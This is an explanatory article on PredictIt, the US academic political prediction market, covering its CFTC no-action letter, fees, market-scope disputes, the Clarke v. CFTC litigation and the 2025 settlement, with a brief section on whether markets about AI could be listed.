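# PredictIt: the academic US political prediction market

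## How PredictIt was founded and how its market works

PredictIt is a website where people in the United States trade small real-money contracts on political events, such as who will win an election or whom a president will appoint. It opened on 31 October 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. Aristotle International, a for-profit Washington company that supplies compliance and identity-checking technology to political organisations, has run it day to day for most of its history. The site operates with the permission of staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. In July 2025 CFTC staff allowed the university to hand the market over to the Prediction Market Research Consortium, a US non-profit with a board of academics. PredictIt is now the Consortium's project, and Aristotle still supports it.

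PredictIt users trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on a candidate's victory trades at 60 cents, an observer can read the price as a forecast that the candidate has roughly a 60% chance of winning. Researchers find these prices interesting because people with money at stake have a reason to trade on what they know rather than what they hope for.

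### Why the market needed permission

US law treats such a contract as a derivative. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's memo *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (2026) quotes the regulator's current definition: "fully collateralized binary options and similar variable payout contracts" that depend on whether an event occurs. "Binary" means the contract pays all or nothing, and "fully collateralized" means each side puts up in advance the most it can lose.

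Registration is the difficulty for a university. CFTC staff (2014) explained in a footnote to their letter to Wellington that contracts of this kind could count as swaps, and that nobody may run a trading facility for swaps unless it is registered as either a designated contract market (a full exchange) or a swap execution facility. According to The Block's *CFTC issues blanket no-action letter on prediction markets* (2026), event contracts still technically qualify as swaps.

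A no-action letter is a way around registration in which a regulator's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement while certain conditions hold. FIA (2018), the futures industry's trade body, called PredictIt's letter an exemption, which overstates the protection it provides. The 2014 letter gave the views of one staff division, the Division of Market Oversight, and did not necessarily represent those of the commissioners. It offered no protection against state law. Staff warned that any change in the facts might void it, and they kept the right to modify or end it at their discretion, a right they tried to use in 2022.

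### The 2014 request and the Iowa model

Victoria University already operated a similar market in New Zealand, where 8,000 people had enrolled, according to the launch announcement, GlobeNewswire's *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014). It also had an American precedent in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research market that the University of Iowa had run under no-action letters issued in 1992 and 1993. The first letter covered a market on the 1992 presidential election. The second followed a request from the Iowa economist George Neumann, who did not want to petition the regulator each time his colleagues opened a new experiment.

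On 26 August 2014, Victoria University of Wellington (2014) asked the division for the same treatment as Iowa, with four changes to the terms. The division accepted all four changes on 29 October.

| Term | Iowa Electronic Markets | PredictIt from 2014 | PredictIt from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 2,000 per election | 5,000 per contract | No limit |
| Most one person may invest | $500 | $850 per contract | $3,500 per contract |
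| Who may trade political contracts | Primarily students, faculty and staff of participating universities | General public | General public |
| Advertising | None | Limited | Limited |

The university presented the $850 limit as an inflation adjustment, since $500 in 1992 had the buying power of $844.99 in 2014. But its request quoted Iowa's limit as $500 for any one "submarket", while PredictIt's $850 applied to each contract, and a market on a party's nomination can hold a dozen linked contracts, one per candidate. The division similarly loosened the trader cap, allowing 5,000 traders in any particular contract when the university had asked for 5,000 in any particular election. It is not clear that anyone at the CFTC noticed the difference, because the division's letter describes Iowa's $500 as a per-contract limit too. Still, these terms gave PredictIt room to grow a good deal larger than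 a comparison of 5,000 traders with 2,000 would suggest.

Open access, however, was probably less of a departure from Iowa's practice than the letter implies. The university's request quotes Iowa's website, where the organisers invited all interested people worldwide to trade in the political markets.

The university argued for the higher trader cap on the grounds that one person can move the price in a thinly traded contract, that a small pool of traders cannot support regional or specialised questions, and that people who sign up and then stop trading take places from others who might know something. Its evidence was mostly press articles, plus a 2008 letter in *Science* by 22 scholars, including Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, who had proposed a modest annual limit on each person's deposits and no limit on the number of participants. The university's stronger point was that nobody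 had produced a study to justify Iowa's number either. It expected no more than a few thousand traders in any contest except the presidential one. By 2017 Aristotle's lawyers had gone back to the CFTC to ask for relief from the 5,000 cap because dormant accounts were filling the long-running presidential contracts, the same problem the university had described in Iowa's case.

The other conditions concerned purpose and money:

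- The university would use the results in teaching and published research, for example in courses on statistical analysis, market theory and trader psychology.
- Three professors and one administrator would oversee the market, without pay.
- Fees could cover only the costs of running it, among them card processing, identity checks, regulatory compliance and operations. There would be no brokers and no commissions.
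- Any advertisement would disclose that the market was unregulated, experimental and academic.

In 2025, the staff relaxed the rule on pay, allowing the Consortium to use trading fees to compensate its board members and fund research.

In April 2012, two and a half years before it let PredictIt open, the CFTC barred the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) from listing contracts on that year's federal elections. The division gave three grounds for treating PredictIt differently. The university did not claim that its contracts would help anyone hedge a risk or set a commercial price, it would run the market without profit, and the low caps gave traders less reason to tamper with an election than Nadex's much larger contracts would have. Usefulness for hedging normally counts in a derivative's favour, so the first ground suggests that the division was judging PredictIt as an academic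 exercise rather than a financial product. That would also explain why the later disputes over who really ran the site, and for whose gain, were so dangerous to it.

### One trade, step by step

PredictIt matches traders who take opposite sides of a contract. Suppose one trader bids 60 cents for a Yes share, which pays $1 if candidate A wins an election. The site matches that bid with a trader willing to pay 40 cents for a No share, which pays $1 if A loses. Together they put in the $1 that one of them will collect. A public order book shows the waiting orders, priced in whole cents from 1 to 99, and either trader can sell their share before the result comes in.

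Under the old limit of $850, the Yes buyer could buy 1,416 shares at 60 cents each, for $849.60. If A loses, the trader loses that money and pays no fee. If A wins, each share pays $1, and PredictIt takes 10% of the 40-cent gain, leaving 96 cents per share, or $1,359.36 in total. Withdrawing that costs another 5%, or $67.97, which leaves $1,291.39. The trader's profit is about $442, compared with $566 before fees, so the two fees take 22% of the gain.

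Schmitz and Rothschild (2019) point out in *Understanding market functionality and trading success* that the withdrawal fee applies to the stake as well as the winnings. Traders who leave their money on the site and trade again pay the fee only once, when they withdraw it.

The university has defended these rates as modest. Its lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*, told the CFTC that card companies charge about 4% on deposits, which uses up most of the withdrawal fee, and that only about a quarter of transactions incur the 10% profit fee, because purchases and losing sales are free. By their account, the profit fee had come to less than 1.25% of all trading volume. Schmitz and Rothschild report a similarly low figure for the two markets on the 2016 Iowa caucuses, where fees were about $35,000 on $4.2 million of trading,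 or 0.8%. But volume makes the fees look small because it counts the same dollars each time they change hands. The fees were 3.6% of the $961,000 that traders actually put at risk in those markets. The average trader lost $5.65, all of it to fees, since traders' gains and losses cancel out before fees.

Both fees very probably still apply at the same rates. PredictIt's help page *Money management and identity verification* mentions fees on profits and withdrawals without giving figures. Two undated trade guides, one from InGame and one from DeFi Rate (*Prediction Market Fees*), put them at 10% and 5% respectively. The InGame guide must be fairly recent because it cites the $3,500 investment limit, which dates from July 2025. PredictIt's *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy* confirms that limit. Under it, the Yes buyer in the example could now hold 5,833 shares.

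In late 2015, PredictIt introduced "margin linking" for markets with several candidates, under which it holds back only the most a trader could lose across the whole market. In its first year, it had held back the full cost of every share, even when the shares could not all lose. For example, a trader might buy No on each of three candidates at 50, 70 and 80 cents, for $2.00 in all. Only one candidate can win, so at least two of the No shares will pay $1 each, and the trader cannot lose anything, leaving fees aside.

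This freed money for people who wanted to bet against overpriced candidates. The Yes prices of all the candidates in one race should add up to about $1. In the market on the Iowa Republican caucus, they had at one point added up to more than $2 by Schmitz and Rothschild's measure (the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer). After the bookkeeping change on 1 December 2015, the sum fell to between $1.10 and $1.20, which meant Yes buyers were still paying somewhat too much.

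### Growth

On the morning of the launch, a test version of the site showed Hillary Clinton at 74 cents to win the 2016 Democratic nomination. Jeb Bush led a tight Republican field at 25 cents, with Chris Christie and Mitt Romney at 21. The announcement does not mention Donald Trump, whose entry into the race later brought in many of PredictIt's users.

The number of funded accounts rose from over 15,000 in 2015 to over 43,000 in 2019, according to figures Aristotle's lawyers gave the CFTC, which Nightingale and Barker repeat. Deposits totaled $31 million in 2016, a presidential election year. Ballotpedia's *PredictIt markets in the 2020 presidential election*, citing the Washington Post, gives a much larger figure of 200,000 subscribers in November 2019. The same report gave a figure of only 3,000 active traders a day, so most subscribers had presumably never deposited money. By April 2023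 the site had listed 6,829 markets.

The 6,160 people who traded in the two Iowa caucus markets risked an average of $156 each, far below what the rules allowed.

### Has it served research?

The division gave its permission for the sake of research. In 2017 the university's side told the CFTC that a hundred academics had signed up for PredictIt's data-sharing programme and that staff had filled 42 requests for data in the previous twelve months. It said that teachers at West Point, Berkeley, George Mason University and the University of Virginia's business school were using the site in their courses. It also named four papers, on subjects such as the order book, Treasury yields and forecasting presidential primaries.

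Bloomberg News looked into the claim in August 2019. Its reporter, Zeke Faux, contacted several dozen of the researchers PredictIt listed as partners. None confirmed relying on the data in their work, and several had not known they were on the list. Aristotle's spokesman supplied 15 papers and presentations from the previous few years.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. An academic can request a data file or show the site to a class without publishing anything from it, and a researcher who fails to confirm a claim has not denied it. But listing academics as partners suggests more involvement than once filling in a form, and 15 papers and talks are few for a market that took in $31 million in a single year.

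PredictIt's data has certainly supported some real research. Three weeks after the Bloomberg report, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a study by Schmitz and Rothschild that used records only PredictIt could have supplied. These covered the orders and trades of every participant in the two Iowa caucus markets, under anonymous identifiers. Schmitz and Rothschild sorted traders by how much they staked, by whether they moved in and out of positions (a rough sign of trading on information), and by whether they found the cheapest way to place a given bet, since a trader can back a candidate by buying Yes on that person or No on the rivals. Finding the cheapest bet was more closely associated with profit than the other two traits were. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it concerns how ordinary people trade when large investors have no reason to take part, and PredictIt's low limits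 make it an unusually good place to study that.

In the same paper, Schmitz and Rothschild report that they could not rebuild the full order book because, for much of the period, PredictIt had not recorded the orders cancelled in its nightly clean-up. They had to infer the best available prices from completed trades. They remark that exchanges save data to make sure they are working properly, and that researchers often need other data. Although PredictIt's legal basis was producing data for researchers, it did not keep all of that data in its first big election season.

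## What PredictIt may list, and its markets on technology and AI

The 2014 letter set exact limits on money and traders but was much vaguer about which questions PredictIt could ask. Victoria University of Wellington had asked to run markets on American and foreign elections, plus "additional event-driven contracts based on significant Political Events". It ruled out anything to do with terrorism, assassination or war, and did not define "significant". The division's staff replied with a shorter list, writing that political contracts would "include" predictions of who would win the party nominations and the presidency, who the vice-presidential nominees would be, and which party would control the next Congress.

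The university later based its case on the word "include". Nightingale and Barker argued in 2023 that the word made the list a set of examples. They pointed out that the same letter allowed no more than five economic contracts at a time and none that competed with a regulated exchange. If staff had wanted to limit political contracts to elections, they could have written that too. This is a good argument about the text, but it is weaker as an argument about what anyone had in mind in 2014, because every specific political contract in both the request and the letter concerned an election.

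### The Ebola email

PredictIt interpreted its permission broadly from the start. Of the first 33 contracts, 14 were not about elections. Traders could bet on whether Iran would agree to a nuclear deal by the end of the year, whether the House would vote to impeach President Obama, whether the government would authorise the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and how many Ebola cases the United States would have in 2015.

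On 24 November 2014 the division's chief counsel, David Van Wagner, emailed Aristotle's lawyer about the Ebola market. Van Wagner accepted that the letter allowed some flexibility and called its examples "non-exclusive", but thought the Ebola question had "no relationship to elections or any other meaningful political question". PredictIt immediately stopped trading in the market, where very few shares had been traded.

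According to Nightingale and Barker, PredictIt never received any other written guidance on how staff read the letter. PredictIt concluded from this email that staff accepted its other markets, because Van Wagner had objected to one. The email only partly supports that conclusion. Van Wagner referred to "certain contracts such as" the Ebola one and told the university to review the letter and make any necessary adjustments, which suggests that the Ebola market was an example of the problem and perhaps not the only one. Still, the phrase "any other meaningful political question" means that some questions unrelated to elections were acceptable.

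PredictIt then wrote its own working definition of a political market, which could concern a notable election at home or abroad, information related to elections (such as polling figures or candidacies), or a high-profile decision by government policymakers, including legislators, regulators and judges. This allowed a wide range of markets. In July 2016, PhillyVoice (2016) picked out ten that it likened to Super Bowl proposition bets. One was on whether a federal court would restore the Washington Redskins' cancelled trademark, and another was on whether a woman would succeed Ban Ki-moon as UN Secretary-General.

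### Tweet counts and the narrowing of 2020

The weekly markets on Donald Trump's tweets stretched the definition furthest. *The Wolves of K Street*, a 2018 article in The Ringer, describes how they began after the 2016 election, when there were few races left to trade. Traders bought shares in a bracket, which was a range for the number of times Trump would tweet that week. One of them, a paediatrician who traded as Jane Kay, studied Trump's public schedule for events that would keep him off his phone. She noticed that whenever he tweeted, other traders panicked and bid up the higher brackets, so she sold to them and bought a lower bracket cheaply. She made over $17,000 in a year. Another trader, Tom Gill, built a mathematical model, put a few thousand dollars into the first week's market, and lost it all overnight when Trump went on a tweeting spree.

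Van Wagner asked Aristotle's lawyer in August 2017 how a count of tweets could be a political contract. PredictIt answered that the press endlessly covered Trump's tweeting as politics, that the markets shed light on trader psychology, and that academics had asked for the data. Kay's account of panicking traders makes the point about psychology plausible. That suggests the markets were useful for research, but the letter also required them to be political.

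The meeting settled nothing, and PredictIt again took the lack of a clear objection as permission. Staff knew what was on the site. In February 2018 they internally circulated a 51-page document on all the active markets, including those on how many times Trump and Mike Pence would tweet. A reporter later obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request.

Staff became stricter in 2020. On 28 May, Aristotle's lawyers spoke by phone with Dorothy DeWitt, then the division's director, about a proposed market on when the government would approve a COVID-19 vaccine. DeWitt advised against the market, and PredictIt never listed it. At about the same time, she introduced a new test requiring markets to be "closely related to the outcome of a particular election".

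It is unclear how this test was supposed to work. DeWitt's example of an acceptable market was one on who would be nominated as Treasury Secretary. A president can make that nomination at any point in a term, so her example fits Van Wagner's looser standard at least as well as her own. This account of the call comes from the university's lawyers, who complain that staff never put the new test in writing.

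PredictIt nevertheless complied and ended the tweet counts. It also stopped listing climate markets after Vincent McGonagle, the division's outgoing acting director, raised concerns. Several universities asked for climate questions in 2021, but DeWitt did not approve the resulting proposals. In June 2022 McGonagle, by then running the division again, suggested that only US election outcomes might qualify, which would have ruled out even the foreign elections named in the university's original request.

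### The 17 disputed markets

In March 2023 the CFTC (2023) published its staff's reasons for wanting to withdraw PredictIt's permission. Staff complained about who ran the site and who received money from it, and named 17 markets as outside the scope of the 2014 letter. Their objection to all 17 was that the markets did not fall within the letter's categories and were not "akin" to them. The university responded market by market, and some of its answers are much better than others.

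**"Will the Court legalize same-sex marriage?" (January 2015).** The university replied in 2023 that this contract concerned a Supreme Court decision on an issue that had been politically significant for over three decades. One of the first 33 contracts had also concerned a Supreme Court ruling, on health-insurance subsidies, and Van Wagner had not objected to it. PredictIt later offered more than 75 questions about the Court, so the university found it "perplexing" that staff had picked out this one. The university's position seems reasonable, at least if "meaningful political question" was ever the standard.

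**"Who will win the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize?" (October 2015).** The university argued that the award is the result of a political process because Norway's parliament elects the committee that awards it. This argument is weak because it would make almost any decision by a body that politicians appoint count as political.

One market, listed in July 2018, was on NASA's estimate of global temperature change for February. The university defended it on the grounds that climate change is a leading political issue and NASA's figure is a key measure of it. It had defended the Ebola market in much the same way, arguing that a serious outbreak would have forced political decisions. Both contracts paid out on a measured quantity, and any political decision would have come later.

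In February 2020, PredictIt ran a market on whether the World Health Organization would declare COVID-19 a pandemic before 6 March. The university stressed that traders were forecasting what officials would do about the virus, not how far it would spread. This distinction between an official act and a measurement is more useful than anything in the staff's letter, and the 2025 wording largely follows it.

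The university also stressed that 17 markets were only about a quarter of one percent of the 6,829 total. But staff had written that the out-of-scope contracts "include" those 17, and that word, which the university had itself relied on, implies that there were others. If a ruling on same-sex marriage was out of scope, dozens of other Supreme Court questions presumably were too, along with markets on pipelines and treaties. The number of markets in dispute must have been far larger than 17, though neither side gave a figure.

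The university has a better argument in the timing. The university told the CFTC that staff had previously objected to only three of the 17 markets, that most were over seven years old, and that PredictIt had listed all of them before the 2020 narrowing. The last one, on the number of Trump's tweets, was still running on the day of DeWitt's call.

### The 2025 wording

The amended letter of July 2025, which came with the settlement of the lawsuit, mostly adopted the university's view. CFTC staff now allow markets on elections and "other significant political questions", as long as these do not involve war, terrorism or assassination. They give a list of what such questions may include:

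- nominations, confirmations and departures of government officials
- court decisions and actions unrelated to criminal proceedings
- official actions by legislatures and legislators, such as introducing or passing a bill
- regulations, executive orders and other actions of executive officials and agencies
- joining, leaving or changing international agreements that do not involve war
- official actions and declarations of international agencies.

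Staff added that the list is not exhaustive, which should prevent another dispute over the word "include". The Consortium's board of academics decides which markets to list within these terms.

Several of the 17 disputed markets would now be allowed. Same-sex marriage, the Iran nuclear deal and the pandemic declaration each match an item on the list almost word for word, though staff had cited them as violations only two years earlier. The three markets on possible criminal charges against Hunter Biden, the former FBI official Andrew McCabe and the football executive Sepp Blatter would probably not be allowed, although a decision to prosecute is arguably an action of the executive branch. A tweet is probably not an "official action" by a legislator, and nothing on the list obviously covers a count of Ebola cases or a temperature.

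Semafor reported in 2026 that the CFTC's chairman had withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have banned wagers on politics, and had told staff to draft a new rule on event contracts.

### Technology and AI

PredictIt had a technology market within weeks of opening. One of its first 33 contracts asked whether the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would reclassify internet access under Title II of the telecommunications law, which would let it regulate broadband providers much as it regulates telephone companies. The question concerned a regulator's decision, so it fitted PredictIt's working definition and would also fit the 2025 wording. The tweet-count markets involved a technology platform, but traders were forecasting how often politicians would tweet.

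No PredictIt markets on AI turned up in a limited search, which also covered TikTok and technology executives in politics. A few may well exist among the thousands that PredictIt has listed. But the history of the rules gives some reason to expect very few on AI:

| Date | Test for a political market | Congress passes an AI bill | An AI model's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Elections or another "meaningful political question" | Fits | Probably does not fit |
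| Mid-2020 | "Closely related to the outcome of a particular election" | Probably does not fit | Does not fit |
| March 2023 | The election categories in the 2014 letter, or something akin to them | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| July 2025 | "Significant political questions", with a list of examples | Fits | Appears not to fit |

PredictIt also listed no new markets from August 2022 until at least April 2023, a period when AI was becoming a major political subject following ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

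Other sites did ask these questions. Kalshi, a fully registered exchange, listed *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, which would pay out if a bill regulating AI became law by the end of 2025. It had drawn $65,897 of trading by about May of that year. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) opened four days after the presidential election. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) asked forecasters whether that budget bill would include a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Political Party To Launch In 2025?* (2025) reported that traders on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, gave Musk a 17% chance of founding a party that year. PredictIt could now list the questions on AI law and executive orders, and very likely the one about Musk.

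A market on whether Congress will pass a law regulating AI by the end of 2027 would fit the 2025 list, which includes passing a bill. No exclusion would apply unless the bill was about something like autonomous weapons, which might count as involving war.

The board would still have to define "regulating AI", and its definition could decide who gets paid. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* required a law that explicitly regulates AI systems, models or development. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a copy of the 2026 version of Kalshi's market, also counts certain bans on exporting AI software. A new export ban could therefore clearly resolve Yes under Kalshi's rules but be disputed under RAND's.

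A market on whether any AI model will score above 90% on some mathematics benchmark by June 2027 appears to be out of scope, though the open-ended list leaves some room for doubt. A company or research group would run the test, and no official would decide anything. The nearest precedents are the Ebola count and the NASA temperature, and staff objected to both. The board could argue that AI is a leading political issue and that a high score would have political consequences, but the university made that argument about the climate without success. The argument would be weaker for a benchmark, because the temperature figure at least came from a government agency.

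A market like that might instead appear on Aristotle's new exchange. In *‘Cadillac’ PredictIt Rejoins Prediction Market Fray, Promises New Markets*, James (2025) reported that the company had won CFTC registration as a designated contract market and planned to expand beyond politics. Contracts there would not depend on PredictIt's research letter.

PredictIt's own markets can therefore offer, at best, forecasts of what governments will do about AI. Those would be useful to someone following a particular bill or court case. They would provide little evidence of how fast the technology is improving, because Congress can fail to pass an AI bill for many reasons unrelated to AI, and a contract on its passage could trade at 10 cents whether AI was progressing very fast or not at all.

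## The attempt to close PredictIt, the lawsuit and the settlement

On 4 August 2022 the Division of Market Oversight withdrew PredictIt's permission. Vincent McGonagle, the division's director, listed nine of the 2014 conditions in a letter that the CFTC (2022) published the same day. His only explanation, one sentence long, was that the university had not run its market in line with them, and he did not say which ones it had broken. PredictIt could not open new markets and had until 11:59 p.m. on 15 February 2023 to close every position.

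The deadline was a serious problem for traders with contracts on the 2024 elections, which were 21 months later. Someone who had bought shares in the eventual winner at 20 cents would have had to sell them for whatever other traders offered in the final weeks before the deadline.

The university knew more about the reasons than its traders did, because CFTC staff had met its representatives on 8 June 2022. Staff told them that Aristotle was running the market, that a university subsidiary was taking money from Aristotle, and that some contracts were out of scope. The CFTC (2023) did not put these complaints in writing until 2 March 2023, when the division withdrew its first letter and issued a second, adding a complaint about fees. In the second letter, the division called the 2014 permission void "as a preliminary matter" and invited the university to object. The university's lawyers, Nightingale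 and Barker, objected on 6 April.

### The staff's reasons and the university's reply

The most serious complaint concerned Aristotle's role. The 2014 letter named three professors and one administrator as the people operating the market, and mentioned Aristotle only in a footnote, as the company that would check traders' ages and identities. The university told the division that, by April 2021, Aristotle provided the website and trading software, drafted the questions, settled the contracts, resolved complaints, answered academics' requests for data, and handled publicity and legal compliance. This left the professors little to do except oversee the company.

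Nightingale and Barker did not really dispute this. They argued that the 2014 letter set no limit on what a contractor could do, and that the university had to outsource the running of a 24-hour financial site in another country as the number of users grew.

Their better argument was that the division had known for years. In May 2017 a staff member sent Aristotle's lawyers 12 questions about PredictIt's profits, purpose and scale, and Aristotle answered them at a meeting in June. That August, the company sent staff a draft request to amend the 2014 letter, written "on behalf of itself and Victoria University". Staff told Aristotle in September that the request had to come from the university. The university sent its own draft in December and another request in 2019. Both documents described Aristotle's work in detail.

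Given this history, Aristotle's role can hardly have surprised anyone in 2022, but the division had not agreed to it. Staff had warned in 2014 that changed facts might void the permission, and they had not granted the amendments that the university and Aristotle wanted. The university replied that the word "may" meant staff had to make findings before the permission could be voided. That argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the arrangement complied with the letter.

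The complaint about the subsidiary was much weaker. Victoria Link, which the university wholly owns, received $2,000 a month. Nightingale and Barker explained that the university had set the sum early on as an estimate of its overheads and never raised it. Aristotle deducted the money from traders' fees and passed it on, so in their view the market was covering its own costs and Aristotle was not paying anyone. They also said the university had disclosed the payment orally in 2017 and in writing in 2021. The 2014 letter barred payment to the people operating the market, and staff did not show that any of this money had reached them.

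Staff also thought PredictIt's fees on profits and withdrawals would probably raise far more than a small non-profit market needed, but they gave no figures. They misquoted the 2014 letter, leaving out the words that allowed fees to cover "operating costs".

The university cited figures on PredictIt's finances. Aristotle had told staff in 2017 that it lost more than $1 million on PredictIt between 2014 and 2016. The market still had an overall loss in June 2020, moved into surplus during that year's presidential race, and was back to an overall loss by April 2023. The university also noted that the profit fee amounted to a small share of trading volume.

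These numbers are good evidence against the claim that PredictIt was making a lot of money from fees. They are less useful for judging whether its costs were necessary, because Aristotle was both the contractor and the source of the accounts, and the expenses included Aristotle's own overheads. The company could also have had commercial aims despite the loss. In 2019 it petitioned the CFTC to write rules for event markets, and asked for looser limits in the meantime so that it could "grow and invest in infrastructure". Presumably it was willing to lose money on PredictIt because it hoped to run a larger market later.

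The remaining complaint concerned the 17 markets that staff considered out of scope. Staff added that supervising PredictIt had taken far more of their time than anyone had intended in 2014. They rejected a request to let existing markets run until after the 2024 elections, saying the violations would probably recur. They suggested that the university or Aristotle could compensate anyone who lost out.

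### The lawsuit and the January 2023 injunction

Thirteen plaintiffs sued the CFTC in federal court in Austin, Texas, in September 2022. They were seven traders (including Kevin Clarke, after whom the case is named), four academics, Aristotle, and an associated company, Predict It, Inc. Victoria University was not a plaintiff.

The plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. They mainly argued that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious" because the division had not explained it. They also argued that the 2014 letter was a licence, which an agency cannot withdraw without following certain steps. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep PredictIt open while the court considered the case.

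The Austin court did not rule on that request for three months. In December a magistrate judge recommended moving the case to Washington, and the February deadline was close, so the plaintiffs went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. They argued that the lower court's failure to rule amounted to a refusal. The appeals court agreed to hear them and on 26 January 2023, 20 days before the deadline, ordered that trading could continue during the appeal.

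The judges heard argument in February. Less than a month later the division issued its second letter, and the CFTC asked the court to dismiss the appeal because the first letter no longer existed. The plaintiffs asked the court to punish the CFTC for violating the injunction. On 1 May the judges refused both requests and made their order more explicit. The CFTC could not close PredictIt, or deter people from trading there, until 60 days after a final judgment.

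### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The plaintiffs won by two votes to one on 21 July 2023. Duncan, who wrote the majority opinion in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), first had to explain why the court could hear the case.

The CFTC argued that only the university was entitled to rely on the 2014 letter, so only it could sue. The agency also argued that any harm to traders would come from the university's decision to close the site. Duncan replied that the Administrative Procedure Act allows a suit by anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action. Traders stood to lose money on their contracts, academics would lose a source of data, and the companies would have to pay for an early shutdown. The site depended on the letter, so withdrawing the letter would cause these harms and restoring it would prevent them. The looming deadline had already distorted prices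 and led traders to withdraw a good deal of money.

All three judges agreed that the case was not moot, meaning that it was still a live dispute. Duncan pointed out that the second letter still called PredictIt's permission void, and a government cannot end a lawsuit by replacing one measure with another that hurts the plaintiffs in the same way.

They disagreed about whether the withdrawal was a "final agency action", which it had to be for a court to review it. The law counts a licence as agency action and defines "licence" broadly, to include any "form of permission". The CFTC said that its staff had no power to license a market and that the letter did not entitle the university to do anything. Duncan thought this missed the purpose of the letter, which the university had requested to get approval before spending money on an unregistered market.

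An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Duncan found that the withdrawal met both conditions. The university could not appeal to anyone higher at the CFTC, and under the agency's own regulation, the holder of a no-action letter "may rely" on it. Duncan took those words to mean that the CFTC had given up some of its freedom to act against PredictIt.

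James Graves dissented. The same regulation says that a no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, so the commissioners could still have sued PredictIt the day after staff wrote the letter. Graves argued that a promise not to recommend a case falls well short of formal consent. He found no court that had treated a no-action letter as a final agency action, and several that had held such letters were informal advice.

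Graves seems to have the better argument about the regulation, because a university can rely on a promise from staff without the commissioners giving up anything. But the CFTC was also in an awkward position when it told the court that PredictIt was "free to continue unabated with or without any staff no-action relief". Its staff had already sent the site a letter setting a deadline, to the minute, for closing every position, which most people would have taken as an order.

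The third judge, James Ho, voted with Duncan but was less confident. Ho acknowledged that the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with decisions in other appeals courts. He thought the judges did not need to settle the question yet, because a preliminary injunction requires only that the plaintiffs are likely to win.

After the court decided it could review the withdrawal, the remaining question was easier. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and the August letter did not identify a broken condition, cite any evidence, or explain why PredictIt had to close its contracts by February instead of letting them run out. Duncan called this "the epitome of arbitrary and capricious action".

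Duncan held that the CFTC's second letter violated the January injunction and that an agency cannot decide first and find its reasons later. The letter also had other defects. If the 2014 letter was a licence, the university was entitled to a chance "to demonstrate or achieve compliance", for example by taking back some of Aristotle's work, but CFTC staff had offered it only a chance to object. They had not explained why past violations made future ones likely, or how much staff time it would take to check. Their evidence for Aristotle's control included remarks that the company's lawyer made in court months after the original decision.

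The CFTC warned that if people could sue over no-action letters, agencies would stop writing them. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* took a similar concern seriously, noting that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also issue such letters. It also suggested that the CFTC's commissioners could get around the ruling by making a new decision themselves. Because they would be a different decision-maker, a court would presumably not dismiss their reasons as an afterthought. The commissioners do not appear to have tried this.

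The court held that the division had probably handled the closure unlawfully, but did not decide whether the university had broken the conditions. It sent the case back to the lower court in Austin, which issued the injunction.

### The dispute over moving the case

The CFTC still wanted the case moved to Washington. That might have helped it, since judges there, unlike judges in Texas, do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit's precedents. On 16 January 2024 the Austin judge agreed to the transfer, partly because the court was so busy that it had been slow to rule on earlier motions and partly because Aristotle and Predict It, Inc. were based in Washington and probably had the most to lose.

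The plaintiffs appealed again and won on 1 March. Smith (2024) wrote in *In re Clarke* that a busy court is not enough reason to move a case. Smith also found that the judge had wrongly compared where the plaintiffs were based, when the test concerns where the events took place. Five of the traders lived in Austin and had bought their contracts there, so the local connections to the two cities were at best equal.

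By then the file was already in Washington, and the Texas court had to ask for it back. Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed to return the case on 22 May, with some reluctance. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), she remarked that it would be easy to keep the case, because she was about to hear a similar challenge to the CFTC from the exchange Kalshi, and that she did not quite understand what the Texas judge had done wrong. But she followed the courts' routine practice of returning cases that arrive too early. The dispute had taken over four months without resolving anything about PredictIt itself.

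Back in Texas, the CFTC asked the court in July 2024 to rule on the written claims alone. In January 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Edney (2025), filed *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint*. The motion sought to add the Washington Free Beacon, a news site that used PredictIt's prices in its reporting, and to argue that closing the market would violate the constitutional rights to free speech, a free press and due process.

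Edney also alleged that the staff's reasons were a pretext. According to Edney, other institutions had cited PredictIt as a precedent when asking the CFTC for permission to list political contracts. Edney claimed that this created a political problem for the agency's leaders, who then told staff to look for grounds to close PredictIt. This would explain why the division acted in 2022 on facts it had known since 2017, and Kalshi was pressing the CFTC over election contracts. But Edney was relying on what documents "would show" if the CFTC handed them over, and the case ended before any court tested the claim.

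### The 2025 settlement

The CFTC had new leadership by the summer of 2025, and the two sides settled in two parts. The first was the amended no-action letter of 14 July, in which CFTC staff accepted most of what they had objected to in 2023.

The letter allowed the university to hand PredictIt over to the Prediction Market Research Consortium. Members of its academic board serve staggered two-year terms, and the Consortium can remove them only for cause, which should give them some independence from the Consortium and Aristotle. The Consortium may hire for-profit companies to run the site from day to day, and the letter names Aristotle as one of them. The Consortium cannot transfer the permission, so a buyer of PredictIt could not keep operating it under the same letter.

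Staff removed the cap of 5,000 traders per contract after PredictIt's lawyers told them that academics believed it was distorting the data. Newcomers could not enter popular contracts that had reached the cap, which made those contracts hard to trade at a sensible price.

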